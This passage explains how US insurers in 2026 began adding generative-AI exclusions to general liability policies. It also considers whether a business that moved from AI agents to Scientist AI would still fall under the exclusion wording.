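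In 2026 ordinary insurers were moving away from AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January. According to the law firm Fenwick, it stops a business's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage and some other claims if generative AI caused them. S&P Global reported in February that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. By July, more insurers were applying to use the standard exclusions, according to a lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

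Businesses may still be able to insure some AI risks. The standard exclusion is optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out that cyber or property policies may cover some losses. Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the risk from general policies and later sold separate cover for it. The start-up Testudo is already trying to sell separate cover for AI. The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether anyone would insure a leading developer against a catastrophe.

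The wording of the exclusions is a poor guide to which path is safer. Their definition, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from a trade group of insurance agents, includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". That describes today's AI agents and probably Scientist AI too, which would also learn from data and answer questions. A business that switched from agents to Scientist AI to reduce its risk would probably still lose its cover.
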